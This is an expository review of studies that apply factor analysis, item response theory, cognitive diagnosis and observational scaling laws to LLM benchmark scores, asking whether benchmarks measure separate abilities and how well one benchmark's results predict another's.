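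Analysts can use models' answers to individual questions to test whether a benchmark such as BBH measures a distinct ability. If it does, a model that does better on one BBH question than its overall level suggests should also do better than expected on other BBH questions. If BBH is only a collection of questions, they will have no more in common with one another than with questions from other benchmarks. Whole-benchmark scores can't be used for this test because they give only one BBH score per model.

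Question-level data also remove the arbitrary choice of how to group questions into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts average scores from many benchmarks on one scale, acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would practically double its weight, even though no model's answers would change.

### Six structures for six benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues ran this kind of check on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested openly available models on the same six benchmarks. The data run to March 2025 and cover 4,287 submissions, 20,743 questions and almost 88 million answers. Besides BBH, the benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA, MATH (only its hardest level), IFEval (following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit) and MuSR (long puzzles, such as identifying a suspect from alibis and motives).

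Fitting a factor model to 20,000 questions at once is infeasible, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted six competing structures to the correlations between those questions, and repeated this 400 times. A result that depended on a few unusual questions would change from draw to draw.

They judged each structure by its comparative fit index, listed under "Fit" below, and by its AUC, which measures how well the structure predicts answers they had held back. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The column for shuffled labels is for a control explained below.

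| Structure | What it assumes | Fit | Fit with shuffled labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One ability behind everything | 0.76 | No labels to shuffle | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities that may correlate freely | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
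| Bifactor | A general ability plus six unrelated extras | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | A general ability plus six extras that may correlate | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The independent structure fits very poorly because it implies that scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. This poor fit rules out the most literal reading of the labels. Yet the independent structure predicts answers as well as any other. A model's results on other mathematics questions are enough to predict whether it will pass a new one, regardless of whether those results reflect a mathematical ability or a general one. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that abilities are separate.

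Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure because it fit significantly better than every simpler structure in all the draws and predicts well. The correlated bifactor fits even better but predicts poorly, which suggests to them that it overfits, meaning that it adapts to accidents in the data. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap in prediction. The hierarchical and correlated structures fit equally well and differ by only nine parameters in how they connect the six factors, yet their AUCs are 0.94 and 0.73. With data from thousands of models, nine parameters shouldn't cause enough overfitting to lower the AUC that much. The software may have had trouble estimating each model's abilities when the factors could correlate freely.

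None of the six reaches the usual minimum fit of 0.90. Hardy and colleagues warn that researchers calibrated such cutoffs on much smaller studies. They acknowledge that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data. Nobody has yet checked whether the same happens with language models.

Under the bifactor structure, the benchmark factors differ a lot in reliability, which is the share of the differences in an estimated ability that reflects real differences rather than noise. Once the general factor is accounted for, the IFEval and MATH factors still have reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, while the other four lie between 0.25 and 0.29. MMLU-Pro and BBH fall to that range from 0.69 and 0.62 under the independent structure, because their questions correlate mostly through general ability. GPQA has a reliability of 0.29 under both structures, which is unsurprising because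 its average score was 30% and guessing among four options gives 25%.

### Shuffling the labels

The bifactor structure's extra freedom would make it fit somewhat better even if the labels meant nothing. To find out how much better, Hardy and colleagues repeated each fit with false labels. With ten questions per benchmark, the procedure would go like this:

1. Fit the bifactor structure to the sixty questions with their true labels.
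2. Shuffle the labels among the questions, keeping ten per label. The group called MATH will now typically hold one or two mathematics questions and eight or nine from elsewhere.
3. Fit the same structure to the same answers with the false labels. It has exactly as many parameters as before.
4. Subtract one fit from the other. The difference is what the true labels contribute beyond sheer flexibility.

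The bifactor structure improves fit over the single general factor by 0.083 with true labels and by 0.037 with random labels, so random labels produce about 45% of the improvement. For the correlated bifactor structure, they produce 87%.

These shares are rough because fit indices don't divide neatly into parts, and because about 15% of the pairs within a shuffled group in the example would still come from the same benchmark, preserving a little of the real grouping. But the fit drops when the labels are false, so the true ones carry information. A good deal of correlation between questions from *different* benchmarks must also remain after the general factor, or factors for random mixtures would have little to explain. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly organise what remains after the general factor.

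### Links that no structure explains

Like IRT, all six structures assume that only a model's abilities link its answers to different questions. Hardy and colleagues tested this for each pair of questions by estimating how much a direct link between the two would improve a structure's fit, and how strong that link would be as a correlation. Even the best structures underestimated the correlations between questions from different benchmarks.

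A shared trait left out of the analysis could produce such links. For example, if some models often write answers in a form that the scoring program can't read, they will fail questions on chemistry, algebra and logic for a reason unrelated to those subjects. If two questions each correlate at 0.3 with this formatting trait, the trait adds 0.09 to the correlation between them. Hardy and colleagues give formatting as one possible cause and stress that a leftover link shows only that the structure is wrong, not why.

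Some of the leftover links could also come from shared ancestry, because many submissions are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models and inherit their mistakes. In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues found that the account that uploaded a model, together with whether the model was still available, explained about 9% of the variance in whole-benchmark scores, twice as much as the model's architecture. They correct for this grouping when they estimate the effects of size and training, but not when they compare the six structures.

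For one pair of benchmarks, MuSR and IFEval, the error is in the opposite direction, and the structures overestimate how closely the two benchmarks' questions are related.

### Size, post-training and rankings

If the six leftover factors are real abilities, they should respond differently to the things developers change. Hardy and colleagues related each factor to a model's number of parameters and to its post-training, the training that follows the initial training on text. In the table, the size slope is the change in a factor when the number of parameters grows tenfold. The last column shows the difference for models flagged as using a chat template, a fixed layout that separates the user's words from the model's. Hardy and colleagues treat the flag as a sign of instruction tuning.

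| Factor | Reliability of the factor | Size slope | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.85 | 1.05 | −0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.66 |
| MuSR | 0.29 | 0.04 | −1.03 |
| BBH | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | −0.08 | 1.82 |

Model size is mostly associated with the general factor. Only MMLU-Pro has a clear slope of its own, plausibly because larger models store more facts than expected from their general level. The other slopes are close to zero. Hardy and colleagues describe the MuSR slope as slightly negative, although their table lists it as +0.04. It varied so much between draws that its sign is not meaningful.

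They also suggest that size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning, as in GPQA and BBH. Larger models do get better at BBH, but they improve because they score higher on the general factor. The part of BBH performance that the general factor doesn't explain is small and unreliable, and it doesn't grow with size. The leaderboard also closed too early to include most models trained to reason at length before answering.

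The chat-template column is the study's best evidence that some benchmark labels mark separate things, because the template flag is associated with a large gain on IFEval's own factor and a large loss on MuSR's. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may harm its looser, story-based reasoning. The IFEval estimate is very stable across draws, but the MuSR estimate is much less so. The flag may also partly reflect how the leaderboard presented the questions. Models tuned on human preferences have nearly the same IFEval coefficient (−0.84) as models with no post-training (−0.86), so the gain is associated with the template flag rather than preference tuning. Hardy and colleagues note that none of these estimates is causal.

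Ranking models by the general factor changes the leaderboard most at the top. The two rankings correlate at 0.86 overall, and about 83% of pairs of models keep their order. But of the roughly 43 models in the top 1%, only one stays there, while 64% of the bottom 1% remain at the bottom. Hardy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that noise determines the top places. But part of the change must be intended, because a ranking by general ability doesn't count special strengths. A model that led the leaderboard because it was exceptionally good at IFEval should fall.

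### Skills named in advance

Hardy and colleagues let each benchmark stand for one possible ability. Cognitive diagnosis, a family of methods from educational testing, starts instead from a list of skills and a table, called a Q-matrix, that records which skills each question requires. The analyst then uses the answers to estimate how well each model has mastered each skill.

The simplest version treats mastery as all or nothing. A model is likely to answer a question correctly if it has every skill the question needs, and otherwise succeeds only by luck. Some questions behave this way. On a BBH puzzle about people trading books, which requires tracking both the order of events and the locations of objects, models with both skills succeeded 74% of the time, models with one skill 22–33%, and models with neither 10%.

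That example comes from *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which applied a neural-network version of cognitive diagnosis to 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five of the same six benchmarks (all but MMLU-Pro). The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to list the skills behind each question, which gave 13,276 different phrases, and merged phrases with similar meanings into 100 skills, such as "quadratic formula" and "word count constraints". Three annotators then judged 780 question-skill pairs, and for 84% of them, a majority said the question needed the skill. The annotators didn't check whether the list had missed any skills that the questions needed.

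In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 35 mathematical abilities with the help of experts and estimated them for 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks. Some of the abilities are areas of knowledge, such as geometry, and others are mental operations, such as solving a problem in several steps.

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) sorted 903 hard MATH questions into 28 groups by the similarity of their text and used these groups as a starting assumption about which skill each question tests. Their method could then add a skill to a question, or move the question to a different skill, based on the answers of 2,765 models. The revised assignments largely kept the original groups. This is better evidence for the groups than fixed assignments could give, although the starting assumption biases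 the result towards the original groups. The sorting also penalised any group that crossed MATH's seven official question types, so the groups' neat fit inside those types was part of the design.

ADeLe, a 2025 system, rates how much of each ability a question demands, rather than only whether the question requires it. A language model rates every question on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or logical reasoning it requires. A tested model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds about half the time. Because the scales have fixed definitions, ADeLe can measure an ability even when all models have it to the same degree, which factor analysis cannot do.

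### What the named skills predict

Arda and colleagues compared their skill profiles with two alternatives. One was ordinary two-parameter IRT, with a single ability per model. The other was IRTNet, a neural form of multidimensional IRT that gives each model hundreds of unnamed abilities. The figures are AUCs for individual answers:

| Method | Abilities per model | Questions seen in training | New questions |
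|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter IRT | 1 | 0.86 | Cannot predict |
| IRTNet | 1,024, unnamed | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| SkillEval | 100, named | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Two-parameter IRT, which uses a single ability, does best on familiar questions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because IRT learns each question's difficulty separately, while the other two methods infer it from the question's text. This also means only those two methods can handle new questions, where the one with unnamed abilities does better than the one with named skills.

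SkillEval's named skills predict a model's score on a whole benchmark better than IRTNet does. On new MATH questions, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.98 for SkillEval and 0.85 for IRTNet. On IFEval, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.72. SkillEval's profiles are also much more stable. When Arda and colleagues retrained it from a different random start, each skill's estimates correlated at 0.96 with the earlier ones. IRTNet's estimates had zero correlation between runs, and between 0.10 and 0.43 after the best possible rotation.

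This stability comes from the map, in which the analyst has fixed in advance which questions define each axis, so the axes can't rotate. An arbitrary map would also keep them from rotating. Suppose models had only one mathematical ability, and an analyst divided the questions into algebra and geometry. The method would still give every model an algebra score and a geometry score. Both scores would be stable and would agree with the model's accuracy on the matching questions, because both would estimate the same ability.

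The checks in *Beyond Scores* have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues correlated each estimated ability with accuracy on the questions assigned to it, a test that any sensible estimate should pass. They also found that estimates of the same ability from different benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.66. This agreement does not show that the abilities are separate, because an algebra estimate from one benchmark might correlate just as closely with a geometry estimate from another. Their method predicts unseen answers well, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks, but as the independent structure showed, good prediction is possible whether or not the abilities are separate.

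A better test is to change the set of skills and see whether predictions get worse. Arda and colleagues tried seven numbers of skills from 50 to 500, and the AUC on new questions stayed between 0.716 and 0.721. If there were about 100 separate skills, merging them into 50 should have lowered the AUC. In another experiment, they tested SkillEval on 200 held-out models. The AUC within each model was 0.68 when SkillEval had no answers from the models and used the same average profile for all of them, and 0.69 when it had 7,618 answers from each. Which new questions a model passes seems to depend mostly on how hard they are for models in general, at least as far as SkillEval can predict from the text. The answers did improve predictions of a model's benchmark scores, cutting the average error on a benchmark from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

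Models also seem to master some skills in a fixed order. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules had also mastered dice rolls. This pattern could reflect distinct skills learned in sequence, but a single ability would also produce it if the dice questions were harder.

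### Whether questions group by their source

Metabench, which Kipnis and colleagues published in 2025, gave early evidence that benchmark scores have a large common part. They used two-parameter IRT and the answers of about 5,000 models to find the most informative questions in six popular benchmarks. According to Arda and colleagues, under 3% of the questions could stand in for the rest, and one factor explained 79% of the variance in benchmark scores. This leaves limited room for separate abilities, but the remaining 21% could still follow the benchmark labels.

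In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda and colleagues checked whether a model's estimated mastery of a skill predicts its accuracy on new questions for that skill, beyond what its overall accuracy already predicts. The correlation was 0.35. When they randomly reassigned the new questions to skills within each benchmark, the correlation was still 0.22. This suggests that most of what the skill estimates add to overall accuracy is information about which benchmarks a model does well on.

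Controlling for the five benchmark scores reduced the correlation to 0.135, and controlling for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks left a correlation of 0.021. An evaluator could therefore have gotten almost all the information in the named skills from a list of subtask scores. The skills could still be real, since a skill and a subtask often cover nearly the same questions.

The benchmark labels also account for much of SkillEval's practical benefit. Arda and colleagues used the profiles to choose one model for each question, which raised accuracy from 61.6% for the best single model to 65.7%. The model with the highest IRT ability got 53% on MATH, compared with 38% for the best single model, but did worse on BBH. Choosing between these two models by benchmark, without a skill map, would have given roughly 64%, although that figure benefits from hindsight.

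Grouping by source showed most clearly when Arda and colleagues left MuSR and IFEval out of the training. On MuSR, choosing models by skill still matched the best single model, at 47%. On IFEval, choosing by skill scored 41%, worse than choosing at random (44%) and far below the best single model (73%). Only 23% of IFEval questions involved a skill with no training questions. For the rest, the method had estimated every listed skill from questions in MATH, BBH or GPQA, and those estimates didn't carry over to IFEval, so a skill with the same name in two benchmarks need not be the same ability.

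These results fit those of Hardy and colleagues better than it might seem. In both studies, IFEval is distinct from the other benchmarks, and BBH seems to measure a mixture of abilities. BBH has almost no factor of its own in the bifactor structure, and in SkillEval's map it contributes only one skill that no other benchmark covers, despite having more than half of the questions. However, the two studies aren't independent, because they share five benchmarks and probably many of the same models. Arda and colleagues also find that instruction-tuned models score higher than their base versions on IFEval skills and lower on MuSR skills in every model family they compared. This supports the MuSR trade-off, but the overlap between the studies limits how much.

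### Few models, many questions

Psychologists developed IRT for tests with far more people than questions. Benchmarks usually reverse this, with thousands of questions and a few dozen or a few hundred models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test the effect of this reversal. They took realistic question properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated artificial answers from known abilities under 18,000 conditions, and checked whether four common estimation tools could recover the true values.

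The classical tools sometimes couldn't finish on large benchmarks. The faster ones could, but they could get both the rankings and the properties of the questions wrong when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Neither condition is unusual, and abilities on a leaderboard can easily form clusters, for instance when many people fine-tune the same base model.

Estimates for individual questions are imprecise when few models are tested. If half of 41 models pass a question, the 95% margin of error on its pass rate is about 15 percentage points, and its discrimination is harder to estimate than its pass rate. Zhang and colleagues estimated 35 abilities from 41 models. They found weak or insignificant correlations for abilities with fewer than ten questions and attributed this to the small number of questions, but the small number of models probably contributed too.

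With 4,000 models, the margin shrinks to 1.5 points if the models are independent. If they instead come in families of 40, and answers to a question correlate at 0.5 within a family, the standard correction for clustered samples leaves the equivalent of about 195 independent models. The real figure for the leaderboard could be higher or lower, but a score matrix clearly holds less evidence than its number of rows suggests. Hardy and colleagues drew new sets of questions 400 times, which protects against odd questions but does not correct for related models.

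Huang and Gu (2026) prove in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* that a practical algorithm can estimate several abilities from a table with missing answers and give valid confidence intervals for them. Their proof assumes that every answer is equally likely to be missing, whatever the model or question. In LiveCodeBench, which answers are missing depends on the model's age, so intervals for such a table could be too narrow or centred on the wrong value.

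## Predicting one benchmark from others

If a few dimensions explain most of the differences between models, an analyst should be able to use them to predict unmeasured scores. This is a harder test than fitting a table of known scores, because the analyst can hide some scores and check the predictions against them. Developers would also like to skip evaluations whose results they can predict from others, since a large evaluation can cost thousands of dollars and take days.

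### Observational scaling laws

The method began with Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's error E on a task to C, the amount of computation in its training. Within one family of models, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the relation is roughly a straight line between logarithms:

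log(E) ≈ β log(C) + α

The slope β and the constant α differ from family to family, and most families come in only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable curve. Ruan and colleagues wanted to pool the families. They supposed that every family turns computation into the same few abilities, each at its own rate, and that these abilities determine the scores. An observational scaling law is the curve that predicts a task from those abilities. They built it in four steps:

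1. Collect a score matrix. Theirs had 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered academic knowledge, school science, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.
2. Extract principal components. Each benchmark score B is approximately a weighted sum of a model's components S, so B ≈ γ·S. They kept three.
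3. Relate the components to computation within each family, as S ≈ θ log(C) + ν, where θ and ν belong to the family. For the first component the line fitted well in every family they could check (R² above 0.9), and for the other two it fitted less closely.
4. Fit a logistic curve from the components to the new task: score ≈ h / (1 + exp(−(w·S + c))). The weights w set how much each component matters, c sets the difficulty, and h is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1.

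This is called a scaling law because of the third step, but the forecast doesn't use that step. The forecast can therefore be made for closed models such as GPT-4, whose benchmark scores are public but whose training computation is secret.

The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and all three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues named the first "general capability", because it is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. They named the second "reasoning", although it emphasises both mathematics and coding, and the third "programming".

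The 97% figure gives more weight to benchmarks with a wide spread of scores, because Ruan and colleagues centred each benchmark's scores but did not standardise them. In their data, HellaSwag scores range from 27% to 89%, but TruthfulQA scores only from 32% to 60%. By a rough calculation from the published scores, TruthfulQA accounts for 2–3% of the total variance, so the three components could capture almost none of its variation and still reach 97%.

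### Sudden abilities and agent tasks

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves on weak models and tested them on strong ones. They split the models by training computation, using that of Llama 2 7B as the cutoff, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. They extracted the components from the weaker models alone, so data from the stronger ones could not leak into the forecast.

Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that models seem to jump from near-chance to high scores at some size. The tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With dozens of models in place of the usual five or so, the jump was a steep but smooth curve. They could often predict where the curve would rise from models that scored barely above chance. Forecasts from training computation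 alone were much worse. Many of the weaker models could already do the two arithmetic tasks, so they made the test for those tasks stricter by cutting the computation limit to a quarter and removing GSM8K from the inputs.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the curves. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. This is the best evidence in the study because they couldn't have tuned the curves to models that didn't exist yet.

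There is less evidence about agents. Ruan and colleagues predicted overall scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model takes many actions in a row. They held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which is at most three of the 27 models in the data. The forecasts for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were close, and HumanEval, a programming test, had a large fitted weight. So scores on short question-and-answer tests contain information about agent performance, but a couple of accurate forecasts are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

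They then made reasonable forecasts for GPQA, MATH and BBH, which are harder benchmarks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They left out IFEval and MuSR because the open models scored too poorly on them. IFEval was the benchmark their method was most likely to fail on, because it has the clearest factor of its own in Hardy and colleagues' question-level analysis.

### Filling in a scorecard

Observational scaling laws need a nearly complete table, and few recent models have taken the same eight tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, dropped that requirement. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, a table in which 76.7% of the cells are empty, and wrote a program called BenchPress to fill the gaps. BenchPress first stretches out percentages near 0 and 100, where a small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability,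 and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts each cell as

overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u·v

where u is a pair of numbers for the model and v a pair for the benchmark. The offsets cover how strong the model is in general. The product u·v covers the ways in which it does better or worse on this benchmark than its general level suggests.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model largely determine that model's scores. They base this on two findings: a simpler completion method predicted hidden scores most accurately when it used two dimensions, and two components explained 91–98% of the variance in the parts of the table without gaps.

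Neither result shows how many abilities there are. The average benchmark has only about 20 scores, so including a third ability could make the forecasts worse even if that ability is real. Among the parts of the data with no missing scores, the one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five components can describe any differences among six models perfectly. BenchPress also uses more than two numbers per model, because the model offset works like a general ability that counts equally on every benchmark.

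The table shows how far its predictions typically miss:

| Test | Scores revealed for each model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each model's scores hidden at random | Half | 4.6 |
| Best five benchmarks | 5 | 3.93 |
| Best five cheap benchmarks | 5 | 4.55 |
| 27 models, using only data from earlier models | 1 | 9.20 |
| The same 27 models | 5 | 4.83 |
| The same 27 models | 10 | 2.57 |

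The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them using the same table they used to measure the error, and they say the choice should be repeated for any other set of scores.

The reliable figure is 4.6. Every row except the first makes the method look better than it is, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and BenchPress is given ten of them, ten errors are zero, and the reported median is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors.

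Even that figure applies only to published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos check BenchPress's guesses by hiding scores they already have, so they can't check its guesses for cells that are really empty. Developers choose which results to report, and if one leaves out a benchmark because its model did badly, BenchPress will probably guess too high. Tests on published scores won't reveal that mistake.

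In one experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took each of 43 benchmarks as a target, hid every other benchmark in its category, and predicted the target's scores again. The error did not detectably change. It rose when they instead hid the benchmarks that correlated at 0.85 or more with the target, whatever their category. A mathematics benchmark therefore helps to predict another one only if the two correlate closely, and a coding or knowledge benchmark can often take its place. The categories may still contain some information, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

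The second component in their table has no obvious name either. Coding and long-context benchmarks are at one end, and competition mathematics and web-search agents are at the other. Several older Claude models score high on it. Claude models also stood out on the second component in Epoch AI's analysis of its own data, but there they were grouped with agent benchmarks. The split may partly reflect the benchmarks' age, since the mathematics end includes AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, two recent contests, while the coding end includes MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, which are years older.

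### Sixteen questions

With question-level data, an evaluator can save even more. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, had 65 models answer the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They then fitted a form of multidimensional IRT in which each model has a general ability g, which counts on every question, and three further abilities θ, which count to different degrees:

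P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(g + k·θ − d)))

Here k holds the question's loadings on the three further abilities, d is its difficulty, and a is its discrimination. Krumdick and colleagues fitted the question properties on 55 models and tested the other ten, repeating this for 20 random splits. For each new model, the program picked one question at a time, whichever should most reduce the uncertainty of its forecasts.

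After 16 questions, the program predicted the model's accuracy on 112 tasks the model had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 points. Each task had 128 test questions, so chance alone could account for up to about 3 points of that error. When the program also took question length into account, it needed 22,000 tokens to reach an error of 7 points, down from 141,000.

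Sixteen right-or-wrong answers give little information about four separate abilities, so the forecasts must depend heavily on the general one. The comparison with ordinary IRT supports this. When both methods had to choose all their questions in advance, one ability worked about as well as four for up to 32 questions. The extra abilities helped with more questions, but at 1,024 a plain regression for each task did better than either method.

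Although the 112 tasks were new to the model, the 55 other models had already answered every question in them. The method therefore can't forecast scores on a benchmark that nobody has run. Krumdick and colleagues also left models that reason at length out of their main analysis because of the cost. Most leading models now reason this way, but a preliminary check suggests that the results hold for such models too.

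### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index compresses scores the most, giving each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which applies the two-parameter IRT formula to average scores on whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

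Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on the old and 27% on the new. The formula puts the model 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. If a second model has been tested only on the new benchmark and scores 50%, its ability is 3 units above the old benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts a score of 95% on the old benchmark. The real calculation fits all models and benchmarks at once, which in the original study meant 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

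The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the original study set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday language, to 0 and its slope to 1. In the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index requires at least four benchmark results for each model and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, now draws on 41 benchmarks.

A single capability score per model predicts much of the variation in benchmark results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a formula using such a score explained 71% of the variance in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability scores also correlated with METR's time horizons, which were not an input to the formula (R² = 0.85). Individual benchmarks that shared enough models with METR's data had a median R² of 0.62 with the time horizons.

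The formula assumes that models have only one ability, so none of this tests whether they do. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is false and say they chose it for simplicity. The index's errors are evidence against it. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The errors vary by developer, as they would if Anthropic had put more effort into code and Google DeepMind into images.

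Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on others. This helps identify a model's strengths, but it isn't evidence of a separate mathematical ability, because a model's index for ten randomly chosen benchmarks would also differ a little from its general index. Epoch AI also rescales each index to match the general one, so the indices can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

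The index also depends on developers treating the benchmarks roughly alike. If a developer trains a model specifically for a popular benchmark, the model's score there will overstate what it can do elsewhere. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. For a similar reason, Ruan and colleagues list leaked test questions as a problem their method doesn't handle.

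### The same forecast from different abilities

"Reasoning" and "programming" components can predict how a model will do on a new task even if models do not have those abilities, because an analyst can rotate the axes here too. Suppose the chance of success on an agent task is the logistic function of 0.8 × general + 0.6 × programming − 1. Written with the sum and the difference of the two abilities, the same formula is 0.7 × sum + 0.1 × difference − 1. The first version suggests that the task needs two abilities in similar amounts, and the second suggests that it depends almost entirely on one. But their forecasts are identical, so held-out scores cannot favour either version.

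Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, show that the same holds for their forecasting model, and address this by fixing the axes in advance. Their data cover 285 models and the 12 benchmarks of the two Open LLM Leaderboards. They model a language model's abilities as the sum of a part shared by its whole family and a part that depends on its size and the amount of training text. They used a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity to choose the number of abilities, which was four.

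Cai and colleagues named the abilities by choosing four anchor benchmarks and requiring each to depend on only one ability. MATH defines mathematical skill, IFEval instruction following, HellaSwag common sense, and BBH logical and linguistic reasoning. The other eight benchmarks could depend on any mixture. Some results are sensible. GSM8K depends strongly on the MATH ability, and ARC and Winogrande depend strongly on the HellaSwag ability.

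The names depend partly on how the abilities were defined, though. BBH defines "logical and linguistic reasoning", so whatever BBH measures gets that name. The estimated ability is also strongly linked to MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and correlates above 0.5 with the MATH and HellaSwag abilities. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, BBH measured almost nothing beyond the general factor. This fourth ability could therefore be mostly the general factor under a narrower name.

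Other findings don't depend on what the abilities are called. The MATH ability rises more with the amount of training text than with model size (slopes of 0.77 and 0.43), and the HellaSwag ability does the opposite (0.38 and 0.84). If one ability lay behind both benchmarks, the ratio of the two slopes would be the same for each, so these models differ along more than one dimension. When Cai and colleagues compared the Yi-1.5 models with their chat versions, the clear difference was in the IFEval ability, which fits the other evidence that instruction following is partly separate.

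A September 2026 extension of the Epoch index to four abilities had the same problem with even less data. Its developers added people to the table, from average adults to committees of experts, because their strengths differ from those of models. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse, and a single scale can't represent both patterns. But only 6% of the cells had scores, and repeated runs of the four-ability version converged on two different sets of axes.

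The runs agreed on the axes only after the developers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill and that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. The developers named the axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently, although they described the scores as well as the other runs did.

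The extension predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did, so it adds evidence for more than one dimension, at least when the table includes people. It adds much less evidence for these four dimensions in particular. The question-answering axis consists mostly of old tests that developers no longer run on their best models, so it may reflect a test's age more than a skill.

### What the methods predict worst

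A benchmark can be hard to predict because its scores are noisy or because it measures something that the other benchmarks don't. Cai and colleagues calculated ranges that should contain a new model's score 95% of the time, and most were narrow, except those for GPQA and MuSR. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores, so collecting more models wouldn't narrow it much. For GPQA the likely reason is noise, since the average model on the second leaderboard was barely above guessing. An evaluator could tell the two cases apart by running the benchmark again with fresh questions. If models keep the same order and the forecast is still wrong, the benchmark is measuring something the others don't.

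BenchPress made larger errors on benchmarks with widely spread scores, few results, or no other benchmark closely correlated with them. It also did worse on weaker models, on models without similar ones in the table, and on new models when it had only much older ones to learn from. The typical error for one model could be 40 times that for another. The Epoch index's difficulty estimates are uncertain and probably too high for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

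A new test of a dangerous capability will often have most of these features: few models have taken it, no other benchmark in the table closely resembles it, and the evaluator cares most about the newest model. CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit software vulnerabilities, is one of the five benchmarks at the far end of BenchPress's second component, so a general score probably captures less about it than about most benchmarks. The median error of 4.6 points is also a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a threshold, because half the errors are larger and a single large one could cause an evaluator to miss a capability that matters.

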